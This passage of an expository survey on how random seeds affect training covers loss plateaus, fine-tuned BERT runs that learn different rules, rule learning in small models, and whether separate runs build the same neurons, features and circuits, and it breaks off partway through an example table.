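Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers also built a task that does. The model receives 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and must produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three particular input bits. It is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. A 16-by-16 matrix A records which inputs matter, with one row for each output bit and three ones in each row:

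output = A × input, modulo 2.

If row 5 has ones in positions 2, 7 and 11, and the input bits in those positions are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 2 and the fifth output bit is 0.

Finding only part of the pattern does not improve a model's predictions on this task. Suppose a model has found positions 2 and 7 but not 11. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it determines whether the sum is odd or even. The model's best prediction is still 50:50, as if it had found nothing.

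Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer model with eight heads on this task. The loss alternated between long plateaus and sharp drops, and each drop came from learning one row of the matrix. In one case, two heads spread their attention almost evenly at step 2,500 but focused on the correct positions for a row at step 3,000. Models with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times. Little in the task favours a particular order, because every row has three ones and none is obviously easier than the others.

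The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions. The plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task almost at once. The difference was largest for matrices with eight ones per row. For these, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but finished training within 1,000 steps with it. The model still had to learn how to combine the bits, so that part was comparatively easy.

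The accompanying article compares this process to a search. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all 16. This fits the results, since rows with about half ones were the hardest to learn and very sparse and very dense rows were easier. However, the correct positions in this task are the same for every input, while an induction head in a language model has to find a different position in every text. Baherwani and colleagues caution that such patterns may develop differently.

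### Why a model can wait so long

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for changes inside small models while the loss was flat. In one task, the model is given 16 numbers and has to add each neighbouring pair and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 17. The first answer is just a copy of the first number. The model learned to copy it quickly, then stayed on a plateau where it got most of the other answers wrong.

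Attention was improving during this plateau. The share of total attention weight on the correct positions rose from near 0 to nearly 0.8 over training, including a noticeable rise between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely fell. Multiplying the attention weights at the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, while multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it.

Gopalani and Hu also retrained the model with one part already in its finished state. Starting with the finished attention patterns removed the plateau. Starting with the finished embeddings did not help, nor did starting with the finished feedforward layer, which processes the information that attention has gathered. This comparison supports the view that attention is the bottleneck, at least in small models on simple tasks. They leave open why attention is so slow to learn.

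Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an explanation based on a simpler model. It receives T tokens, each made of d numbers, and the answer depends only on the last token. The model has to learn where to look and what to do with the token it finds there. Let a measure how much the model favours the last token over the others, and let w measure how well it has learned to turn that token into the answer. Both start at 0, and early in training they change at these rates:

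rate of change of w = (1 + a) / (T√d)

rate of change of a = w / (T√d)

At first, a doesn't change, because w is 0 and attending to the right token doesn't help until the model can use it. w grows slowly because the model spreads its attention over all T tokens, so the useful one contributes only a small part. As w grows, it starts to increase a, which makes w grow faster, and the loss eventually drops suddenly. With 512 tokens of 64 numbers each, T√d is 4,096. Doubling the number of tokens slightly more than doubles the time before the drop.

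Feedback of this kind can turn a small early difference into a long delay. Suppose the useful signal in a model grows by 0.1% per step, and the skill appears when the signal reaches a certain strength. A run that starts at a hundredth of that strength needs about 4,600 steps, and one that starts at a ten-thousandth needs about 9,200. Both signals would be too weak at the start to affect the loss, but the runs acquire the skill about 4,600 steps apart. If the signal grew a tenth as fast, the gap would be about 46,000 steps.

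The theory explains why plateaus are long, but only suggests why their length might vary between seeds. Zucchet and colleagues simulated their simple model with five seeds, which changed the starting weights, the data and the target, and all five runs closely followed the predicted course. This is probably because the 1 in the equation for w pushes w in the right direction from the first step, whatever the starting weights are, so chance has little influence on the timing.

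Chance may matter more if a skill needs several patterns at once, or if a partly correct pattern is useless, as in the 16-bit task. The early signal could then depend much more on the random starting weights. None of these studies tests this idea directly, but a small experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows that a model's starting point can change when a skill appears. They trained 160M-parameter models on ordinary text from four seeds, starting either with random weights or with weights briefly trained on artificial sequences. The extra training tended to make in-context repetition appear earlier, but it had no consistent effect on pattern completion.

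It is also unclear whether extra attention heads help a model find the right pattern. Baherwani and colleagues suggest they do, but in Zucchet and colleagues' task, doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%. Zucchet and colleagues did not adjust the learning rate for each model size, which may explain some of the increase.

### How regular phases can contain irregular skills

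Average scores can hide large differences between runs. Suppose a model can learn 1,000 independent skills, each with a 50% chance of appearing by step 20,000. The share a run has learned by then will usually be within about 2 percentage points of 50%, so two runs will have almost the same average score. Yet they will differ on about half of the individual skills. Real skills are not independent, since several may rely on the same attention head, but the same principle applies. The phases in earlier studies come from averages over many benchmark questions or thousands of predicted tokens, and these averages can change on schedule even if the individual items don't.

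The scale of a graph also affects how large the spread between runs looks. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from step 1,000 to step 2,000 is the same as from 50,000 to 100,000. A spread of a few thousand steps late in training would be nearly invisible on such an axis. If the axis runs from step 1 to step 143,000, the gap between steps 60,000 and 63,600 takes up about 0.5% of the width, while an equal gap between steps 2,000 and 5,600 takes up almost 9%.

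Chang and colleagues found that when one of their five GPT-2 runs learned a token early, the others usually did too. They dated each of a million single-token predictions to the point where its smoothed loss curve had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. The logarithms of these dates had an average correlation of 0.84 between runs.

Even with that correlation, a token can be learned at very different steps in different runs. Suppose that the dates of different tokens typically vary by a factor of 3 around their average. With a correlation of 0.84, the date of a single token could then vary by a factor of about 1.6 from run to run. A token that runs typically learn at step 10,000 would often be learned between about steps 6,400 and 15,500. The consistent order reported by Chang and colleagues and the widely scattered dates reported by Baherwani and colleagues could therefore both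 be right.

The two groups also studied different things. Much of what a model learns about a typical token depends on how common the token is and which words usually come just before it. Copying a long string of numbers depends on several heads with complementary patterns. It would make sense for skills of this second kind to have less predictable dates, but the formation of a single attention pattern can be very regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they could predict when induction heads begin to form from two training settings:

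steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. For the Pythia settings, the formula gives about step 390. Model size made no significant difference. When the researchers repeated six of their configurations with three seeds each, the dates varied little.

They measured the strongest induction head in each model, so they dated the first appearance of the pattern in any head. A skill may need more than one such head, and the correct token must then become more probable than every other token. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, in-context repetition, the task that relies most directly on induction heads, was among the earliest to appear.

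*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple skills in nine larger models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The skills appeared at different points in training in different models, but in a similar order. The models differ in design and training data as well as seed, so the results can't show how much of the variation in timing comes from chance.

Chang and colleagues dated single tokens and Baherwani and colleagues dated single prompts, so neither measured when a run acquires a skill as a whole. A direct test would date a few hundred prompts for each skill in every PolyPythias run and compare the medians across runs. Nearly matching medians would mean that most of the reported spread comes from the choice of prompt, while medians thousands of steps apart would mean that the runs acquire the skill at different times.

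## Equal test scores, different learned rules

Two training runs can reach the same score on an ordinary test but learn different rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (trained further) 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on one task. All 100 models did almost equally well on new examples of the task. But on sentences designed to show which of two rules a model had learned, some models were right about two-thirds of the time and others were never right.

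### One BERT, fine-tuned 100 times

The task was to decide, given two sentences called a premise and a hypothesis, whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The training examples came from the MNLI dataset. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

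On MNLI examples kept out of training, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of these examples.

In one MNLI example, the premise "Finally she turned back to him" implies the hypothesis "She turned to him". A model could get this label from who did what, or from a shortcut that treats a premise as implying any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. Both rules give the right label here, but they give different labels when the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor".

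McCoy and colleagues tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts like this one. The table shows the results for five types of pair in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't imply it. A model that always used the shortcut would score 0% on all five.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
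| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every run failed on passive sentences (last row), while success on the other four types depended heavily on the seed. No run followed a purely grammatical rule, since even the best scores are well short of 100%. Every run accepted at least 93% of the overlapping pairs in which the premise implied the hypothesis. The best run also rejected 55% of those in which it didn't, so it can't have been guessing or relying only on the shared words.

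The shortcut doesn't work for every MNLI example. In one exception, a character leaves his mare behind and borrows another animal, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals' names. All 100 runs got this example wrong, so the training data evidently didn't contain enough counterexamples to rule out the shortcut.

### Why the training data doesn't decide

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. Two rules that give the same answers on the training data can have the same loss, so small influences, such as the order of the examples, can decide which rule a model learns.

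McCoy and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They think training could settle into many different settings of the weights that are about equally good, and that chance determines which one a run reaches. They suggest that runs would agree more if models had stronger built-in preferences, or if the training data covered more kinds of sentences.

They also expected the models to vary even more if pretraining were repeated from new seeds. Other work shows that underspecification also occurs outside fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues cite several teams, including D'Amour and colleagues, that found differences between runs on stress tests. They also cite the MultiBERTs as a case where social biases varied much more than the loss.

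### Separate regions of low loss

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether McCoy and colleagues' models also differed in their weights. They compared pairs of models by mixing them. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of models A and B, then

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

gives the weights of a mixed model, for any α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two originals. Models with equal loss are linearly mode connected if no mixture has a higher loss than they do. If some mixture does, there is a barrier between them, and its height is the largest increase. For example, if A and B both have a loss of 0.45 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.70, the barrier is 0.25 high.

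Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on the overlap pairs in HANS with the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected to one another, but there were clear loss barriers between the groups. The team measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, so the difference between the groups was detectable without the HANS sentences.

They then sorted all the models into two clusters according to the barriers between them. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its score on the overlap pairs much better than the sharpness of its loss did. Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly, and researchers have often linked it to how well models generalize.

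The smaller cluster did worse on the overlap pairs but tended to do better on another part of HANS, with pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", so neither cluster simply learned the better rule. This is puzzling because a model that relied only on shared words would get these pairs wrong too. Models near the boundary between the clusters behaved in intermediate ways. All 100 accuracies on MNLI fall within a range of 1.2 percentage points, but their distribution differed significantly between the clusters.

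To check whether more training would bring the two groups together, Juneja and colleagues followed models during fine-tuning on a different task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. These models also formed two clusters. As training went on, some of those near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster, but those well inside either cluster moved further in. A model's cluster partway through fine-tuning may therefore indicate which rule it will end up with.

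A barrier can also appear between two models that compute the same thing but have their units in a different order. The order of units in a network is arbitrary, like that of the attention heads within a layer, so mixing two such models would average unrelated weights and probably raise the loss. Juneja and colleagues used a standard method to look for a better matching of the units and found that the existing order was already the best. This makes sense because their models all started as the same BERT. For models trained from different random weights, a barrier would be much weaker evidence of different rules.

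Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers in which the two groups differ. They took the ten best and ten worst runs on the overlap pairs and built combined models from the first layers of one run and the remaining layers of another. If the switch came early, the combined model was almost as accurate on MNLI as the originals, whether or not the two runs came from the same group. If more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first run, combining runs from different groups lowered accuracy significantly, but combining runs from the same group barely changed it.

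The groups therefore seem to differ mainly in their later layers. All the runs started with the early layers of the same BERT, so this may not be true of models pretrained separately. The study left out the 80 runs in the middle, so it can't show whether the change from one group to the other is abrupt or gradual.

### Learning to form questions

Models trained from scratch don't share an inherited starting point. To study which rules they learn, researchers often use a small artificial version of English in which the model turns statements into questions:

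- **Training example:** "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"
- **Test sentence:** "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

The training example fits two rules. Under the linear rule, the model moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. Under the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, it moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For the test sentence, the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model scores 100% on such sentences if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear rule.

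The training data also includes statements that the model only has to copy. Some are centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the test sentence. Others are right-branching, with the clause at the end. The centre-embedded statements show that a subject can be separated from its verb, but not how to turn such a sentence into a question.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer models on various mixtures of these statements, using 50 seeds for each mixture. Every model answered all the ordinary test questions correctly. On the sentences that separate the rules, the results depended on the copied statements:

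| Statements to copy | Rule the models learned |
|---|---|
| All right-branching | Neither rule; accuracy was about 25%, close to guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | Linear in every run |
| A more even mixture | Linear in some runs, hierarchical in others, and neither consistently in many |
| All centre-embedded | Mostly hierarchical |

Very small changes in the data could strongly affect which rule a model learned. Adding 1% of centre-embedded statements led the models to learn the wrong rule instead of no rule. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made a model much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

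Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern when models had to put verbs into the present tense. Given "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", a model should produce "smiles" to match "zebra", but might produce "smile" to match "peacocks". When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models scored below chance on sentences like this one. As that share rose to 50%, most models learned to match the subject.

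#### More layers, sharper disagreement

Zhao and colleagues trained question-forming models with 80 seeds per setting, for 600,000 steps rather than the 300,000 that Qin and colleagues used. When the share of centre-embedded statements reached 10%, mean accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules jumped from near 0% to 80%. But some runs still followed the linear rule and scored 0%, while others scored between 80% and 100%.

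Even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded, some runs learned the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the statements may not have been varied enough, though they didn't test this.

Another experiment varied the number of layers, with 90% of the copied statements centre-embedded. Most three-layer models scored around 70% and few reached 100%, so most seem to have followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Individual six-layer models were therefore more consistent in the rule they followed, but their scores differed more from one another.

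#### Rules that change during training

Qin and colleagues found that models trained on the original version of the task all learned the linear rule first, scoring 0% on the sentences that separate the two rules at about the time the training loss levelled off. Some later began to use the hierarchical rule, a delayed change that researchers call structural grokking. The early linear stage is therefore consistent across seeds for this training recipe, but whether a model later switches rules depends on the seed.

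In some runs, accuracy on these sentences kept fluctuating until the end of training. Qin and colleagues measured this by total variation, the average change in accuracy, up or down, between consecutive checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A run that alternated between 40% and 70% would have a total variation of 0.3, and a run that stayed at 100% would have 0.

In the five mixtures tested this way, every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%, and the runs that ended in between were unstable. Mixtures closer to even produced more unstable runs. An unstable run's score depends on when training stops. If one run ends at 30% and another at 80%, the seeds may not have led to different rules, because each run might have passed through both scores in its last few checkpoints. Anyone comparing seeds on a test like this needs several late checkpoints from each run. Training loss and ordinary accuracy don't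 reveal the instability, since both stayed steady while the rule was changing.

### Can inspection reveal the rule?

The internal workings of two models that behave identically on ordinary data might still show which rule each will apply to unfamiliar data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using 79 question-forming models that differed essentially only in their seeds. They checked the first three layers of each model for an attention head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model began its question. The head had to give that word more than 20% of its attention in at least 80% of ordinary sentences.

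Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those mostly followed the hierarchical rule. Of all the hierarchical models, 85% had the head. By these figures, about 53 of the 79 models were hierarchical, so always guessing "hierarchical" would be right 67% of the time. Checking for the head improves on that guess only a little. Finding it raises the probability that a model is hierarchical from 67% to 76%, and not finding it lowers the probability to about 40%.

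The head also doesn't seem to make a model hierarchical. When Li and colleagues replaced its attention pattern with an average or uniform one, accuracy on the separating sentences changed by less than 1 percentage point on average. Other parts of the model may have compensated, or the head may simply tend to develop in models that learn the hierarchical rule.

A larger experiment used 270 very small models that judged whether parentheses were properly nested. In the training data, a string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could get every answer right just by counting. The string "())(" distinguishes counting from checking the nesting, because it has two opening and two closing parentheses but isn't properly nested.

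For these models, the training settings often predicted the learned rule better than the attention heads did. Li and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. On new models with familiar settings, predictions from depth, width and weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero) scored 0.95, and predictions from the heads scored 0.85. When the combination of depth and weight decay was new, the settings scored only 0.54, while the heads scored 0.73. Inspecting the heads is therefore most useful when nobody has tested other runs with the same settings.

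Some of these models also learned a rule that the experiment wasn't designed to detect. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 classified the test strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it would have got many of them wrong. Li and colleagues think the models learned the rule early in training and suppress it only on familiar data. The rule scores about 55% on the test strings, so a researcher looking only at the scores might have concluded that these models were switching between counting and nesting.

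### Would larger models or more varied data settle it?

One might expect a large model trained on varied text to avoid this problem, because its training data should include many sentences that rule out the wrong answer, and it should have enough capacity to learn the right one.

Qin and colleagues' experiments partly support this. They kept the number of centre-embedded statements the same but varied how many different sentence structures those statements had. With fewer than five structures, the models learned the hierarchical rule only for sentences similar to those they had copied. With 5 to 20, their accuracy swung during training and different seeds gave different results. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues also cite work by Mueller and colleagues in which models pretrained on natural text, such as Wikipedia, later formed questions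 hierarchically.

But varied data can also make runs agree on the wrong rule. In another experiment, 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, and the researchers varied the structures of the remaining 1%. With enough different structures, the models reliably learned the linear rule. Agreement between seeds is therefore not evidence that the models learned the intended rule.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Zhao and colleagues' larger Qwen model relearned the format of a multiple-choice exam more reliably than the smaller one. But among their models trained to form questions, the six-layer ones split between two rules, while the three-layer ones didn't. In Li and colleagues' parentheses experiment, two-layer models were more likely than three-layer ones to learn nesting, and the three-layer models varied widely. Weight decay made the models more consistent, but it favoured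 nesting in two-layer models and counting in the others. Li and colleagues write that scale reduces the effect of chance without eliminating it, though they didn't test larger models.

Even broad pretraining may not ensure that runs learn the same rule if a later stage of training uses narrower data. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, and their 100 runs still differed on who visited whom. That model has about 110 million parameters, and the question-forming models have at most about 19 million. None of these experiments tested which rules models with billions of parameters learn across repeated training runs.

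## Whether different runs build the same internal components

Two runs that give the same answers, even on tests that distinguish one rule from another, may still compute them differently. Suppose two models pass the Mary-and-John test, where the prompt repeats "John" and the correct continuation is "Mary". They might use the same algorithm, such as finding the name that has appeared only once and copying it. They might also use the same kinds of component, such as an attention head that copies names. The match might even be exact, with head 3 in layer 5 copying names in both models. Evidence so far, mostly from small models, suggests that algorithms and kinds of component often recur across seeds, but that most individual components have no close counterpart in another run.

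### Why a component's number means nothing

Each feedforward layer contains thousands of units called neurons. The layer adds up their contributions:

output = Σ out_j × σ(in_j · x + b_j) + constant

A layer of neurons computes the sum Σ_j out_j σ(in_j · x + b_j), where x is the input, in_j and out_j are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron j, b_j is its bias, and σ is the activation function. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so neurons 7 and 200 can swap all their weights and biases without changing the output. Attention heads in the same layer can be swapped in the same way.

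Random starting weights don't favour any position within a layer. If two independent runs of GPT-2 Medium, which has 4,096 neurons per layer, each developed one neuron for the same job in the same layer, the two neurons would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of having the same number. Researchers therefore have to match components by what they do. Runs that share an initialization are an exception, because a finished model can keep traces of its starting weights. Unlike neurons within a layer, layers can't swap places, because each works on the output of the layers before it, so researchers can still ask whether matching components appear at similar depths.

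### Few individual neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for matching neurons across the five GPT-2 Medium runs of the Mistral suite. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one run, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four runs.

With nearly 100,000 candidates per run, the best match will be fairly good by chance. The team therefore repeated the search after replacing the candidates with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. A neuron's excess correlation is the average correlation of its best matches among real neurons minus the same average for mixtures. The team called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

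Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the GPT-2 Medium run passed (about 1.3%), compared with 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 160M is close to GPT-2 Small in size and has a much smaller share.

These percentages depend on the cutoff, which the team says has no principled basis. One-to-one matching can also miss shared functions. For example, one run may have a single neuron for every form of "on", while another has one neuron for "on" with a space before it and a second for "on" without. Neither of those two neurons may match the first run's neuron closely enough to pass the cutoff.

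The neurons that recur across runs are often easy to interpret. Many respond to a particular word or part of a word, and some respond to the previous token or to the position in the text. For 18 of the 26 letters, a recurring neuron responds most strongly to the letter alone and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.

Models trained from different seeds share kinds of neuron more reliably than they share individual neurons. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, become increasingly common in the second half of the layers. In the final layers, they are outnumbered by neurons that lower the probability of such a set. This pattern is very similar across seeds, although most neurons in one model have no close match in the others.

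*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked when universal neurons formed during five GPT-2 training runs. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at later stages. Disabling them raised the loss significantly, so the models rely on them.

### Comparing whole layers

Two layers can hold the same information even if none of their neurons match. In this invented example, two models with two neurons each process four texts:

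| Text | Model A, neuron 1 | Model A, neuron 2 | Model B, neuron 1 | Model B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

In model A, neuron 1 distinguishes text 1 from text 2 and does not respond to the others. In model B, neuron 1 groups texts 1 and 3 against texts 2 and 4. No neuron in one model correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. But if we plot each text as a point, with one axis per neuron, model B's points are model A's points rotated by 45°.

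Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, ignores such rotations. Let X and Y be the tables of activations for two layers on the same texts, with one row per text and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high if texts that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. In the example, the top of the fraction is 8 and the bottom is 2.83 × 2.83 = 8, so CKA is 1. Swapping neurons doesn't change it either, so researchers can compare layers without matching any neurons first.

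Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used CKA to check whether their results depended on the seed. For each of four training recipes, they trained a 14-layer model with 254 million parameters from three seeds, for 10 billion tokens each. Within each run, they calculated CKA between every pair of layers, which gives 91 values. They then correlated these values between seeds. The average correlation was between 0.9926 and 0.9955, depending on the recipe.

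Cheng and colleagues compared each run's layers only with other layers of the same run, so their result doesn't show that the three runs learned the same features. Layers 5 and 6 could be similar to each other in every run even if layer 5 represented quite different things from one run to the next.

The high correlation is also partly due to the models' architecture. Each layer adds to the output of the previous one, so neighbouring layers tend to be more alike than distant ones whatever the model has learned. The seed check doesn't include the correlation between runs with different recipes, which would be a useful baseline. Three of the recipes began with training on artificial data, and the runs within each seem to have inherited most of their starting weights from that stage. But shared starting weights can't be the main reason for the agreement, because the ordinary recipe had no such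 stage and gave the highest correlation.

Comparing the layers of different runs with CKA would be a more direct test. Brown and colleagues did this for the fine-tuned BERT models that had learned different rules, though all of them started from the same pretrained weights. CKA distinguished the two groups only in the later layers, which agrees with their experiments on combined models.

Runs that look alike overall can also differ in how they develop. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of a small model using maps that place tokens close together if the model's parts respond to them in similar ways. The large-scale layout was very similar in all four, but only in seeds 1 and 2 did some tokens break away from the main body of the map during training. The researchers don't know what caused the difference, and they examined seed 1 much more closely than the others.

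### Features that depend on the measuring tool

If single neurons are the wrong unit, researchers can look for features, which are directions in a layer's activations that represent some property of the text. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each set of activations from a few features in a large dictionary.

The autoencoder's results depend on its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data from one language model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. They saw this dependence on the seed in three language models, though its extent varied with the type of autoencoder.

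In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another autoencoder. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features individually contributed little, and most responded to rare surface details of the text.

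The unstable features weren't just noise, though. In an artificial dataset where Gerasimov and colleagues knew the true features, some groups of features each lay in a space with only a few dimensions. Different autoencoders found the same spaces but divided them into different features, as models A and B describe the same four points with different axes.

Both studies vary the autoencoder's seed but not the language model's, so they can't show how many features two separately trained language models share. They do show that such a comparison needs a baseline, which is the share of features that two autoencoders have in common when trained on the same model. If that baseline were 30%, and autoencoders trained on two different models shared 27%, most of the mismatch could come from the autoencoders. Someone who saw only the 27% might conclude that the language models had little in common.

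### The same algorithm with different parts

Algorithms are easier to compare on a task where researchers can work out the possible solutions in advance. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two operations from a mathematical group, such as two rearrangements of five objects, and name the single operation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

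Two networks could add hours on a 12-hour clock using the same algorithm but different angles. On this clock, 5 + 9 is 2. One network could represent each hour as a turn of 30°, so that 5 becomes 150° and 9 becomes 270°. These add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2. The other could use 150° per hour. After removing full turns, 5 becomes 30° and 9 becomes 270°, which add up to 300°, again the angle for 2.

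For groups in general, the network represents each operation a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = tr[ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)],

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the correct answer, ab. Each group has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use one or more of them.

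Chughtai and colleagues trained two network designs on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm, but the representations they learned varied. The team trained networks with 50 different seeds on rearrangements of five objects. Most often, a network learned two representations, typically one that records only whether the number of swaps is odd or even and one made of 4-by-4 matrices. Some networks learned other representations, or more than two, but none learned the one made of 6-by-6 matrices.

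The order also varied, although the odd-or-even representation consistently came first. The researchers describe this as evidence that networks share general principles ("weak universality") but not the particular features and circuits ("strong universality").

The claim of a single algorithm depends on whether the team identified that algorithm correctly. In the network that the team studied most closely, the predicted scores explained 84.8% of the variation in the output, and removing the rest did not change the loss. A different algorithm that used the same matrices might also pass some of these checks. Language models also learn many tasks at once, and most of those tasks have no known list of solutions.

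### When induction heads and similar components form

A circuit is a small set of connected components that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits throughout training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of these models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the Mary-and-John task, formed between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 3,800.

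These dates come from one run at each size. Each size has its own starting weights, so a shared initialization can't explain the agreement. But all the Pythia sizes trained on the same texts in the same order, which could have helped align the dates. The repeated runs by Aoyama and colleagues are a more direct check for induction heads, which formed at similar steps in each run. The date for name-mover heads is less certain, because the PolyPythias runs passed the Mary-and-John test at different steps, although a model needs more than a name-mover head to pass.

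The algorithm for this task was more stable during training than the individual heads that implemented it. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass that information on, and name-mover heads then copy the other name. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, yet the model could still do the task. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step of the algorithm came from the expected kinds of head. After the circuit had formed, this share stayed fairly steady, generally above 50%, and was above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer.

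The models from 160M to 2.8B all used broadly this algorithm, with small differences in the kinds of head involved. But when Brown and colleagues compared Pythia models with CKA, the middle layers of the 2.8B model were unlike those of every other model they tested with at least a billion parameters. They used versions trained on deduplicated text, which may not be the runs that Tigges and colleagues studied. If the finding holds for both versions, models can share an algorithm for one task even when their layers represent text quite differently overall. The 2.8B model's design also departs from the trend in the rest of the family, and with only one run, either the design or the seed could explain its unusual layers.

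## Separating the effects of initialization and data order

Most suites change both the initialization and the data order with each new seed, so they show the total effect of chance but not how much each contributes. The few studies that change one at a time find that either can make a difference on its own. Their results differ on which matters more, partly because they measure different things.

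### A crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers choose several initializations and several data orders and train a model on every combination. Each result then splits into parts:

score = overall mean + initialization effect + data-order effect + interaction + remainder

The interaction is what a particular combination of starting weights and data order adds beyond their separate effects. It would be large if one set of starting weights did badly with one data order but not with the others. The remainder is the variation between runs that share both the starting weights and the data order, such as variation caused by rounding on graphics processors. Measuring it requires training the same combination more than once.

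Suppose a team combines two initializations with two data orders and trains each combination twice, with these test scores in percent:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization A | 55, 57 | 59, 61 | 58 |
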